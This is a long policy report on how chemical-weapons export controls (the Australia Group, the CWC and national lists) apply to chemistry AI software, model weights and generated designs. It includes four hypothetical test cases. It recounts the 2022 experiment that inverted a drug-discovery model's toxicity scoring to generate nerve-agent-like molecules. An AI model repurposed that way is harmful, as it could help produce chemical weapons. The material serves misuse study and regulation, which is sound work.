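# Export controls and the Australia Group applied to chemistry AI software and models

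## Chemistry AI tools and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge out of the country. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from buyers they distrust. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a glass-lined reactor can be used to make a pharmaceutical ingredient or a nerve agent, and the exporter may have no way of knowing which one the buyer intends to make.

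Forty-two countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls related to chemical and biological weapons through the Australia Group (AG), an informal body that agrees common lists of items whose export should need a licence. Officials drew up the chemical lists mainly with precursor chemicals, reactors, valves and pumps in mind. Chemists now do a good deal of their design work with software and trained artificial intelligence (AI) models, some of which can propose new toxic molecules as readily as new medicines. Whether the controls cover these tools and the designs they produce depends largely on legal definitions that predate the tools.

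### Four kinds of tool

Molecular-modelling packages are the oldest of the tools at issue. The user enters a molecule's atoms, the bonds between them and often their positions in space. The package then uses physics, or approximations to it, to calculate the shape the molecule will take, how stable it is and how tightly it might bind to a protein. It outputs numbers and three-dimensional pictures. Pharmaceutical companies, universities and makers of paints and batteries use these packages, and little in the software is specific to toxic substances.

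Property and toxicity predictors take in the same kind of structure but skip most of the physics. They are trained on large collections of measured compounds and estimate values such as solubility, boiling point, vapour pressure, or the dose that would kill half of a group of test animals (the LD50). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, asked a working group of 15 experts to review the field. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites models that averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests for 190,000 chemicals. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on toxic and harmless substances. The animal tests were only 81% reproducible. The comparison is impressive, but an average over so many chemicals gives little assurance about any one unfamiliar molecule.

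Generative chemistry models take the properties a user wants, sometimes with a starting molecule, and propose structures that might have them. In a common arrangement, a generator suggests molecules, one or more predictors score them, and the scores guide the next round. The output is a list of structures, usually written as short strings of text, each with a predicted score. *De novo molecular design* (Schneider, 2026) describes such systems as a more efficient way to search the enormous number of possible molecules than traditional screening, in which a laboratory tests large collections of existing compounds. The same generator will search for safe or dangerous molecules depending on which properties the predictors score highly.

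A retrosynthesis tool works backwards from a molecule the chemist wants to simpler starting materials. It returns one or more routes, each a sequence of reactions, sometimes with suggested reagents and conditions. Older programs relied on reaction rules that chemists wrote by hand, while newer ones learn the rules from databases of past experiments. The OPCW experts point out that making a warfare agent has historically required access to precursors and specialised equipment, as well as tacit knowledge, which chemists gain through years of troubleshooting and scaling up. They think retrosynthesis tools can make planning a route easier and faster. Someone must still buy the materials and do the laboratory work, the stages at which export controls have traditionally operated.

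The four kinds increasingly come bundled together. Some suppliers offer a cloud service, reached through a website or a programming interface, while others install enterprise software on the customer's own machines. Open-source tools are free to download and run locally, and some tools come built into automated laboratories. The method of delivery has legal consequences, because a customer who installs a program receives a copy of it, whereas a customer of a cloud service receives only the answers. According to the OPCW, some suppliers of synthesis-planning tools do little or no verification of their users.

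### The 2022 experiment

Public debate about these tools largely began with a short paper that Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published in March 2022. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US drug-discovery company. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference about how drug-discovery AI might be misused. The company's scientists said they had never thought much about the matter.

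The company's commercial generative model normally rewards molecules for predicted activity against a disease target and penalises them for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team rewarded toxicity instead and aimed the search at compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on an in-house server, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's chosen threshold. They included VX and other known warfare agents, although none of these were in the training data. Many of the others were new, and the toxicity model predicted that some would be deadlier than the known agents.

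The team did not synthesise any of the molecules, test their toxicity or assess whether a chemist could make them, and it did not run retrosynthesis software on the results. The figure of 40,000 is therefore a count of structures that a model scored highly, not of usable weapons. The model did generate real agents, which is fair evidence that the search was heading towards dangerous molecules, though the team had set it up to do so. The predictions for the new molecules deserve less confidence because, by the team's own analysis, the generated molecules sat in a region of chemical space quite separate from the pesticides, pollutants and drugs used to train the toxicity model. Predictors are generally least reliable on substances unlike those in their training data.

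The paper drew attention outside chemistry. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers went on to brief the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and their co-author Filippa Lentzos, of King's College London, thought the work could be a starting point for policy. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. Much of this objection is sound, because a government or group that wants a nerve agent can choose a known one, and its main difficulty will be making and handling it. But novelty matters for export control even if it doesn't matter to a poisoner, because a control list can name only the chemicals its drafters have thought of.

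Urbina and colleagues wrote that their generator was built on software similar to freely available open-source programs, and that public databases held suitable toxicity data. They suggested that developers voluntarily restrict access by offering models through an interface the provider controls and releasing code and data only on request. Legal restrictions on sending models, code or data abroad have to come from export control law, which consists of several layers of rules.

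### From treaty to national law

The system is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997. The Australia Group summarises the treaty as a ban on the development, production, acquisition, retention, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* describes two articles that affect trade. Under Article I, a state may not assist or encourage anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Under Article VI, it must ensure that nobody develops, produces, transfers or uses toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) for prohibited purposes. The treaty also places specific restrictions on trade in the chemicals named in its three schedules.

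The treaty treats any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose as a chemical weapon, even if no schedule lists it, so newly invented agents are covered. But the schedules list only chemicals, not software, and the treaty's obligations fall on states. Each state has to pass its own legislation to bind companies and individuals. Australia did so with the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994, which the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) identifies as the statute enforcing the treaty there. The OPCW experts acknowledge that the OPCW, the treaty's own organisation, has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although they want it to take part in discussions on the subject.

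United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 was adopted on 28 April 2004. According to the Australia Group's summary, it obliges all states to combat the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to keep them from non-state actors such as terrorist groups, and to have appropriate domestic measures in place. Those measures include export controls, but the resolution does not list the items to control, and countries have met the obligation in very different ways.

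The AG supplies the detail that the treaty and the resolution leave out. It publishes control lists of goods, software and technology whose export should need a licence, and guidelines for judging applications. "Technology" here roughly means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Australia Group's *Introduction* says that participants "do not undertake any legally binding obligations", and the arrangement depends on shared commitment and the strength of each country's own measures.

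An exporter commits an offence only under binding national or European Union law. Australia, for example, has a single national list, the Defence and Strategic Goods List, with separate parts for munitions and dual-use items. According to Defence Export Controls (2026), the Australian government's export control office, the list draws on four international groups: the AG, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Australia also adds some controls of its own. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

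An AG decision changes nothing for companies in a participant's territory until that participant amends its own rules. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, the United States amended the EAR in 2024 to match an AG agreement to control certain instruments for automated peptide synthesis, among other items. Because each participant implements AG decisions itself, two participants can interpret the same AG wording differently, which is awkward when old wording has to be applied to a new product.

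### The Australia Group

The AG began after United Nations investigators found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought at least some of the precursors and materials through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but the controls differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed that the countries concerned align their rules. Fifteen of them and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*.

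Further scandals widened the scope of the controls. In the late 1980s, the press and governments exposed a network of Western suppliers that had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and controls on precursors tightened as a result. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) dates the extension to biological weapons to 1991. Controls on manufacturing equipment and on related software and technology came later, as did provisions aimed at terrorists. Brockmann, a researcher associated with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, takes this record as a sign that the AG can adapt when events create the political will, but notes that it has undergone no major reform in the past ten years.

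There are now five common control lists:

- chemical weapons precursors
- dual-use chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, with related technology and software
- dual-use biological equipment, with related technology and software
- human and animal pathogens and toxins
- plant pathogens

The precursor list in the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) has 91 entries, and many of those chemicals are not on the CWC schedules. For chemistry software, the equipment list matters more than the precursor list because it contains the group's provisions on chemical software and technology.

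Australia permanently chairs the AG and provides its small secretariat. The AG makes its main decisions at a yearly plenary, usually in Paris, and normally meets once more between plenaries. All decisions require consensus, so any participant can block a new control. Brockmann reports that outside observers often complain that this process is slow for emerging technologies, but also judges the AG the most consistent of the four groups at agreeing changes to its lists. The public record on AI is thin. The Australia Group (2026) reported after its June plenary that participants had discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2025) had used almost the same words a year earlier, and neither statement mentions a decision to control chemistry software or models.

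The Australia Group has grown from 15 countries to 42, and the European Union participates in its own right. An applicant must be a party in good standing to the chemical and biological weapons treaties, must make, export or tranship controlled items, and must have an effective licensing and enforcement system. Existing participants then decide by consensus whether to admit it. Mexico joined in 2013 and India in 2018, and no country has joined since. Other countries can declare that they will follow the guidelines and lists without becoming participants. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025.

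Neither China nor Russia belongs to the Australia Group (AG). Brockmann observes that the AG is the only one of the four groups in which Russia takes no part, and this has spared it much of the paralysis that has affected the others since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China has sponsored three General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which gave developing countries a platform for criticising such groups. The absence of both countries is a practical problem because a Chinese or Russian supplier of a comparable product answers only to its own government's rules, and buyers can find another source for software more easily than for a large corrosion-resistant reactor.

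The Australia Group's "no undercut" policy is meant to stop exporters in one member country from picking up business that another has refused. A government that receives an application essentially identical to one that another participant has denied must consult that participant before approving it. The policy applies to denials for items on the Group's lists, but not to denials based on the end use of an unlisted item.

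### Lists and end use

That exception reflects a division that runs through all export control law. A list-based control applies to the item itself. For instance, the equipment list in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels with a volume between 100 and 20,000 litres if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of certain resistant materials, such as glass, titanium or high-nickel alloy. A vessel that meets this description needs a licence even if the buyer is a legitimate vitamin manufacturer, while a 90-litre vessel falls outside the entry. Exporters and customs officers can check a product against such an entry using its data sheet.

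Governments can approve exports that require a licence. According to the Australia Group's *Activities*, they refuse an export only where they have a well-founded concern that someone will divert the item to a weapons programme. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list factors for officials to weigh, which include the recipient country's capabilities and aims, the plausibility of the stated use, the role of brokers and any record of earlier diversion. The exporting government alone makes the final decision.

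An end-use control depends on an item's intended use. Under the same guidelines, governments must require authorisation to export an unlisted item if they have told the exporter that it may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter who is aware of such an intention must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Lawyers call this a catch-all control. It could in principle apply to any program or data file, which makes it useful for a technology that changes faster than the lists. However, it depends on the government or the exporter knowing about the possible weapons use. A company that sells to a customer with a convincing story, and hears nothing from its government, has no reason to apply for a licence.

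The difference matters more for software than for physical equipment. A reactor can be controlled according to its volume, but it is hard to find an equivalent technical threshold that would separate a dangerous chemistry model from a harmless one, because a change to the scoring can turn one into the other. Brockmann recommends that the AG explain the limitations of list-based controls more openly and put more emphasis on the alternatives for intangible transfers, which take place electronically or through speech or teaching, with no physical shipment. Many exports of chemistry software are intangible transfers.

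### Four test cases

Four hypothetical transfers show where the legal concepts are hard to apply. In each, the sender is in a country that applies the AG lists.

In Case A, a software company licenses a general-purpose molecular-modelling package to a chemical manufacturer in another country, which installs it on its own computers. The package has thousands of users in industry and universities. It can model toxic molecules as well as any others, but nobody designed it for that purpose. The issue is whether any control list includes this kind of software and, if none does, what the company would have to know about its customer for a licence to be required.

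In Case B, a researcher has tuned a generative model to favour toxicity, much as in the 2022 experiment. The model's weights leave the country. These are the numbers it learned in training, and together with its architecture they make a working copy. The researcher either emails the weights to a single colleague abroad or posts them on a public website for anyone to download. The file is the same either way, but export control law generally treats published information differently from private correspondence. A prior question is whether a file of numbers is software, technology or neither.

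In Case C, a company sends a foreign partner only a model's output, not the model. The output is a file of several thousand generated structures with high predicted toxicity. None of the compounds appears on the CWC schedules or on an AG list. The file contains no instructions for making them, and no laboratory has confirmed that any of them is toxic or even that it can exist. Officials would have to decide whether the file is specific enough to count as technology, and for what product.

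In Case D, a user in another country opens a hosted retrosynthesis service in a web browser, enters a target molecule and receives several proposed routes. The program and its weights stay on the provider's server. The provider may know only the user's email address and payment card, and may never look at the query. If there is an export here, it could be the access to the software, the answer sent to the user, or the assistance the provider has given.

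## Which chemistry software the control lists name

The Australia Group's chemical equipment list covers only one narrow kind of chemistry program, although its title ends with the words "related technology and software". The latest version is dated 12 March 2026. The Australia Group reported further updates to its common lists after the June 2026 plenary but did not mention a new software entry in its statement.

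### The Australia Group's software clause

The list has four sections. Section I describes nine kinds of plant equipment, including reaction vessels, storage tanks, pumps and incinerators for destroying chemical weapons. Section II describes toxic gas monitors, Section III covers technology and Section IV covers software. Section IV controls software only where Section I or II specifically indicates it. The only mention of software in those two sections is in Section II, which lists "dedicated software" along with the monitors and their detectors.

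Monitors also have to meet one of two technical tests. They must either run continuously and be able to detect chemical warfare agents or listed precursors at concentrations below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, or be designed to detect cholinesterase-inhibiting activity. Nerve agents block the enzyme cholinesterase, so the second kind of monitor can warn of a nerve agent without identifying it.

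A molecule generator counts as software. The Australia Group defines software as one or more programmes or microprogrammes (elementary instructions held in special storage inside the machine) "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A programme is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into a form it can execute, so source code qualifies along with finished applications. A programme sent over the internet probably qualifies too, even if it is not fixed in anything tangible while it travels, because a copy sits on a disk at each end and the list defines export to include transmission as well as shipment. A file of model weights is harder to classify, because it holds numbers rather than instructions.

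But the generator must also appear in Section I or II, and it doesn't. It has no connection with a vessel, valve or gas monitor. A retrosynthesis tool isn't listed either. One of its routes may well call for a glass-lined reactor of a listed size, but only the reactor would need a licence.

Toxicity predictors come closest to being named. Some estimate from a molecule's structure how strongly it will inhibit cholinesterase, which sounds similar to what the second group of monitors does. But Section II covers monitoring equipment and its dedicated software, and a predictor takes no measurements and can assess a molecule that nobody has made. A version of the predictor would be covered if a manufacturer built it into a listed monitor to help interpret readings and supplied it only for that monitor.

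The list's general notes do not fill the gap. Under one of them, governments should not let exporters defeat the controls by transferring a whole plant, on any scale, designed to make a warfare agent or a listed precursor. This can bring in a plant whose individual parts are all too small to be listed, but it does not cover a program that helps an engineer design a plant.

Section III is much broader than Section IV. It covers technology "directly associated with" any chemical warfare agent, listed precursor or listed piece of equipment, to the extent that national law permits. Written instructions for making a precursor may therefore need a licence even if the program that generated them does not. Even when a program is not listed software, its exporter must still check any information supplied with it, such as a library of reaction recipes.

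### Software on general sale

Section IV also exempts software in the public domain and what is often called mass-market software, even if an entry would otherwise cover it. The mass-market exemption applies only if the supplier sells the software from stock at retail selling points without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail order, electronically or by telephone. The software must also be designed for the user to install without further substantial support from the supplier.

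Exporters of chemistry software sometimes think they need this exemption when they do not. The list does not cover a program that no entry names, however the company sells it, even under a negotiated contract with on-site installation. At present the exemption can apply only to gas-monitor software, which usually comes with the instrument.

The exemption would matter a great deal if the AG ever added molecule-design software to the list. Many enterprise packages would probably fail the second condition, because the supplier's staff help install them and connect them to the customer's databases. A cheap program on a public web shop would probably pass both. A supplier that vetted its buyers, much like the restricted access that Urbina and colleagues recommended after the 2022 experiment, would arguably be selling with a restriction and could lose the exemption. The wording made sense for boxed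 software, because programs on general sale were impractical to control anyway. For design tools, it would burden suppliers that vet their buyers more than suppliers that don't.

### The national entries

The United States goes further than the AG on one point. Its dual-use list is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and the letter D in that number marks software. An item that is subject to the regulations but matches no entry is classified as EAR99, and needs a licence only in special circumstances, such as a prohibited end use or an embargoed destination.

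ECCN 2D351 is the US version of the AG's gas-monitor provision. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online text (current to 12 August 2026), it covers dedicated software for the monitors in a companion equipment entry. The entry defines "dedicated" as "committed entirely to a single purpose or device". A general chemistry package would not meet that definition, even if a customer used it to interpret monitor readings. In December 2024, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added the AG's technical note on how to measure a monitor's detection limit to the US regulations.

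ECCN 1D390, which has no counterpart in the AG's current equipment list, covers process-control software "specifically configured to control or initiate" the production of chemicals in ECCN 1C350, the US entry for precursors. Process-control software runs a plant by opening valves, holding temperatures and starting each stage in order. The entry applies to a program only if someone has set it up to make a listed chemical. It has no minimum scale, whereas the AG's entry for reactors begins above 100 litres. On its wording, the software for a one-litre laboratory reactor could need a licence even though the reactor does not.

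Both entries apply for chemical and biological weapons reasons and generally require a licence for destinations outside the AG. Neither covers software for designing a molecule, predicting its toxicity or planning its synthesis. The American list's closest entry to design software is a biological one, ECCN 2D352, which covers certain programs for gene-synthesis machines.

The European Union and the United Kingdom number their dual-use entries much as the United States does, and both have a 2D351 entry for gas-monitor software. The *UK export control list 2025* (2025) prints a letter beneath an entry to show which international agreement it came from (A for the Australia Group, W for the Wassenaar Arrangement). Since the US entry 1D390 has no source in the Australia Group's list, the EU and the UK have no Australia Group commitment to match it. A German supplier of plant software may therefore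 be able to export a configured program without the licence an American competitor would need.

Both lists changed in late 2026. A new version replaced the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) on 20 November 2026, after about a year. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the new version follows decisions that the AG and two other groups took in 2025. The trade-software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) summarises the additions, which are mostly for chipmaking, electronics and special materials, and mentions nothing about molecule design. The additions include a chemical, 1,1,3,3-tetramethylguanidine, and "certain libraries", which fall under information security rather than chemistry.

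In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced similar changes, again to reflect the AG's 2025 review. It singles out semiconductor equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reproduces the notice's November update, which gives 1 December 2026 as the date the regulations were due to take effect.

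### Software built for weapons work

Governments keep separate, stricter lists for military items, and these come closer to covering chemistry design tools than the dual-use lists do. Many AG participants base theirs on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. *The Export Control Order 2008, Schedule 2* (2008) is the British version. The Wassenaar software entry, ML21, includes software specially designed or modified to develop or produce material on the munitions list, including chemical warfare agents. It also covers software for determining the effects of chemical weapons, and software specially designed for military use that models weapon systems.

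A program that simulates a cloud of nerve agent drifting across an airfield fits the wording on effects quite well. An ordinary toxicity predictor doesn't fit, despite the similar vocabulary, because it estimates a property of a substance. The effect of a weapon also depends on how much is released, how it spreads and who is in its path.

For a generator, the main concern is the wording on development. If a military laboratory commissioned a model to find variants of VX that are easier to store, the developer would be building a tool to develop warfare agents, and it would be hard to argue that ML21 does not apply. Adapting a commercial drug-discovery program would not avoid the control, because the entry also covers modified software.

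The 2022 experiment is a less certain case, because Urbina's team aimed its search at VX only to demonstrate a danger, and most of the resulting structures were not known agents. The exporter's lawyer would say that a molecule nobody has made is not material on a munitions list. A licensing officer could reply that development includes design, so a search aimed at a named nerve agent is an early stage of development. The officer has the better argument if the tool targets a listed agent, but that argument is weaker if the tool rewards high toxicity of any kind.

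American law splits these controls between two sets of rules. The State Department administers one of them, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which contain the US Munitions List. Category XIV of that list covers chemical and biological agents and associated equipment. Under a note in the eCFR text, software "directly related" to articles in the category falls under the munitions rules. The note's examples also involve detection, and describe equipment containing algorithms, spectral databases or alarm settings that the Department of Defense paid for, to identify or monitor warfare agents.

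The phrase "directly related" looks broader than "specially designed" and would probably cover a generator built to produce nerve agents. It can hardly cover a general modelling package, which is no more closely related to nerve agents than to aspirin. Less sensitive military items stay on the Commerce Control List, where ECCN 1D607 covers software specially designed for developing or producing them. These items include tear gases and other riot-control agents, so a tool built specifically to develop a listed tear gas could need a licence under that entry.

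### Case A, the controller and the agent

The company in Case A exports its general-purpose modelling package, since a copy leaves the country. No chemical or munitions entry applies, because the package is not dedicated to a gas monitor, controls no plant, and was not built or altered for weapons work. The company therefore needs no list-based licence on account of the chemistry. In the United States the package would normally be EAR99, though encryption features might move it into an information-security entry, as they might for software unrelated to chemistry. This result does not depend on the mass-market exemption, so it does not matter that the company negotiates each contract individually. The company could still have to apply for a licence because of what it knows about its customer.

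Now suppose the company sells the package with a controller for the customer's plant. If the controller is a general product that comes without recipes and that the customer will program, 1D390 does not apply. Some process-control software falls under another American entry, 1D999, but that entry requires a licence only for North Korea.

If the supplier loads the settings for making phosphorus trichloride, the controller's software meets every element of 1D390, because the chemical is a listed precursor as well as a common ingredient of pesticides and flame retardants. The supplier then needs to apply for a licence even if the customer's business is respectable, though that is a reason for the government to grant it.

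The modelling package would probably keep its own classification if it remained a separate program that the company could remove from the bundle. That reasoning would not hold if the package calculated the temperatures and feed rates and sent them straight to the plant, because it would then be doing process control itself. A licence for listed equipment does not necessarily cover everything shipped with it. Under the AG's list, approval of the equipment extends to the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it, but the provision does not mention software.

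The word "configured" is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out by issuing commands to other programs or machines. If an agent can operate a reactor and run many reactions but has no settings for any listed chemical, it is exported as general process-control software. If the customer later asks it to make phosphorus trichloride and it works out the procedure without help, the customer has configured it abroad, after the export.

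If the supplier ships the same agent with a stored protocol for the precursor, 1D390 very probably applies, even if the agent also does hundreds of other things. The entry requires a specific configuration, and a program can have several. Having other uses would be a good defence under 2D351, where the software must have a single purpose, but the word "dedicated" does not appear in 1D390. It should not matter either if the protocol consists of plain English instructions to the model, since they serve the same function as a conventional recipe file. The entry does not expressly cover that point, so a cautious exporter would ask for an official classification.

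To fall under 1D390, the agent must also control or start the production. A retrosynthesis tool that prints a route for a chemist to follow does neither. If a supplier connects the tool to an automated reactor and configures the system to make a listed precursor, the combined software can fall under the entry, even though the part that plans the route has not changed.

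## When model weights and generated designs count as controlled technology

The Australia Group controls information much more broadly than software. A generative model that no software entry names could still need a licence under Section III of the equipment list if its weights are technology "directly associated with" a warfare agent, a listed precursor or listed equipment. A list of molecules the model produced could also need a licence on the same basis.

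### The definition of technology

The Australia Group defines technology as "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of a product". The information can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints, diagrams, "models, formulae, tables" and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training or consulting.

"Development" includes every phase before production, from design research and design concepts to prototypes and pilot plants. Choosing which molecule to make is part of design, so information can be technology for a chemical that nobody has made yet. "Use" is narrower. It means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishment, which are things people do to machines, and it does not include consuming a chemical in a reaction.

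Section III exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It also applies only as far as national legislation permits. For example, a participant whose laws do not allow it to license telephone conversations can control less than other participants and still follow the AG's text.

The drafters probably had engineering models in mind, rather than trained chemistry models, when they listed "models" between "diagrams" and "formulae" in the definition. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Definitions of Terms* has the word in the same place in a similar list. That part of the regulations dates from March 1996, long before companies were sending generative chemistry models abroad, although BIS revised its definition of technology in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016).

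In SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, Brockmann concludes that technical data could "conceivably" include algorithms, training data and fully trained models. That seems right, because the lists only give examples of the forms information may take and don't exclude model weights. But technical data in any form, even a blueprint, is controlled only if the information in it is necessary for a listed product. Most chemistry models are unlikely to meet that condition.

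### The "required" test and the US entries

National lists usually narrow the control further by covering only technology that is "required" for a listed item. The US defines "required" technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the test for "required" technology with an imaginary product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Three manufacturing techniques together let a factory make a version that runs at 399 megahertz, and adding two more raises the speed to 400 or above. Only the last two are "required", because they bring the product up to the controlled speed, even though the factory also needs the first three to make it.

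Most chemicals on a control list have no performance threshold. For these entries, the US definition relies on the ordinary dictionary meaning of the item, so phosphorus trichloride is controlled simply for being phosphorus trichloride. A company's unpublished reaction conditions for making it would probably be required technology, but general instructions for running a distillation column would not be, since they apply equally to thousands of other substances.

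Several products can share required technology, so an exporter cannot escape the control merely by showing that the same information also helps to make a pesticide. But if information is useful for a very wide range of purposes, that is good evidence that it is not peculiar to the listed item. BIS also uses the phrase "peculiarly responsible" in its definition of "specially designed", where it gives the example of a garage door opener, which can send a signal that sets off a detonator but is not peculiarly responsible for detonating anything. Equipment that meets the standard has a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function.

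The Commerce Control List applies these definitions to chemicals through several technology entries, which have the letter E in their numbers. According to the eCFR text, the main ones are:

- 1E001, which includes technology for developing or producing the precursors in ECCN 1C350
- 1E350, for technology for facilities designed or intended to produce those precursors
- 1E351, for technology for disposing of them
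- 1E355, for technology for producing four toxic chemicals on CWC Schedules 2 and 3 (PFIB, phosgene, cyanogen chloride and hydrogen cyanide)

For precursors, the first three entries generally require a licence for destinations outside the AG. According to eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, the last entry requires a licence only for countries that have not joined the treaty, with exceptions for Israel and Taiwan, and officials review each application individually.

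The technology entries cover more whenever the chemical list grows. The Federal Register records that BIS left 1E001 unchanged when it added 24 precursors to 1C350. Because 1E001 refers to 1C350, it automatically covered information about making the new chemicals.

Information about warfare agents themselves mostly falls under the munitions rules as technical data. Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data Technology*, a guide from a US national laboratory, lists exclusions from that term, including scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. In countries that follow the Wassenaar munitions list, technology for military items has its own entry, ML22.

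The American munitions note on detection equipment funded by the Defense Department has a counterpart for technical data that comes close to describing model weights. The eCFR text mentions "coefficients" among the equipment's contents, and weights are coefficients in the ordinary mathematical sense. The Commerce list also has a technology entry, 1E002.g, for libraries (technical databases) that enable certain detection equipment to work. Both provisions deal with detecting agents rather than designing them, but they show that American regulators have been willing to treat a file of numbers as technical information and have named such files when they wanted to control them.

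### Are a model's weights technology?

Weights fit the definition of technology better than that of software, because they are numbers rather than instructions. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control authority in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Rozenshtein was writing about large general-purpose models, but the reasoning applies equally to a chemistry model. The United States classed the weights of very large models as technology when it briefly put them on its control list as entry 4E091, in which the E denotes technology.

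A more recent American action does not settle how models are classified. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an AI company, a letter imposing a licence requirement on two of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging and foundational technologies, and a rule that allows BIS to tell a company that a specific export of any item needs a licence. Since an item can be a commodity, software or technology, the department did not have to decide which a model is.

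Even if weights count as technology, they fall under the AG's Section III or under 1E001 only if they are necessary for a listed chemical or a listed piece of equipment. Weights are necessary for the use of the model, but this does not meet the requirement because no chemical entry lists the model.

A general chemistry model will almost certainly fail that test. Its training covers a wide range of molecules, most of them unrelated to weapons, so like the garage door opener, it can contribute to a controlled result without being peculiarly responsible for it. SIPRI similarly concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would in most cases not meet the "required" test, even if the finished model did.

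Tuning makes the question harder. Brockmann suggests looking at how developers selected, labelled and structured the training data, because these choices increasingly reveal what the developers intended the model to do. A model tuned on compounds related to a single nerve agent is much more closely connected to a listed item than one trained on a million drug-like molecules. The tuning plays the same role as the last two techniques in the 400-megahertz example, since it takes the model from general ability to the controlled result.

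The comparison works best if the tuning is in a separate file. Developers sometimes store it as a small set of adjustments that the recipient adds to a public base model. An official could then treat only the adjustments as the required portion. If the developer has merged the adjustments into the base model's weights, the part concerned with nerve agents is hard to identify, and the official would have to classify the whole file.

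In Case B, a researcher sends abroad a model tuned for toxicity in general. Each entry on these lists covers a particular chemical or a defined group of chemicals, regardless of toxicity, so high toxicity is not the controlled characteristic of any of them. A model trained to favour low lethal doses may generate some listed agents, as Urbina's did, but it is hard to say that its weights are peculiarly responsible for any one of them. The researcher may also have reversed a toxicity score without retraining the generator, in which case the generator's weights are the same as in the drug-discovery version.

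Chemists already know the structures of sarin and VX, so nobody needs a generative model to discover them. A model might be necessary to find an unknown agent, but that agent will usually not be on a list, and the technology controls apply only to information about listed products. The argument for control is therefore strongest for a model tuned to find new members of a class of chemicals that a list covers as a whole.

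The AG's phrase "directly associated with" is looser than "required", and a licensing officer could rely on it in a country that has adopted it word for word. As with munitions software, the officer could also argue that development includes design research, which fairly describes tuning a model on the relatives of a nerve agent. On this reading, Case B would need a licence if the researcher had tuned the model towards a named agent or its chemical family. Under either wording, the argument for requiring a licence is weak if the model only favours toxicity in general. If the developer built the model for a military agent programme, the munitions rules provide a more direct basis for control. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, model files may be controlled technical data when the system was specially designed or adapted for an article on the US Munitions List.

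Models trained on confidential manufacturing data are the other serious candidates for control, though they have attracted less attention than toxicity generators. A producer of listed precursors might train a model on its plant records to recommend temperatures, catalysts and feed rates. Those records would probably fall under 1E001 if the company emailed them to a customer outside the AG. If the customer can recover much the same information by querying the model, sending the weights has the same effect as sending the records.

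*Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs*, from the Canadian legal publication Lexpert, warns that language models trained on restricted plans or specifications could reveal them. The risk depends on what the model has retained, so the exporter would need to test what it can reproduce. A model that has learned only general trends from its training data may reveal nothing specific to a listed chemical.

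### Designs and other outputs

A model's outputs are easier to classify than its weights because officials can read them. The Just Security article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing American law clearly allows controls on outputs. The legal definitions of technology and technical data describe what the information is needed for and do not mention who or what produced it. Manufacturing instructions for a listed precursor are therefore equally controlled whether a chemist or a model wrote them.

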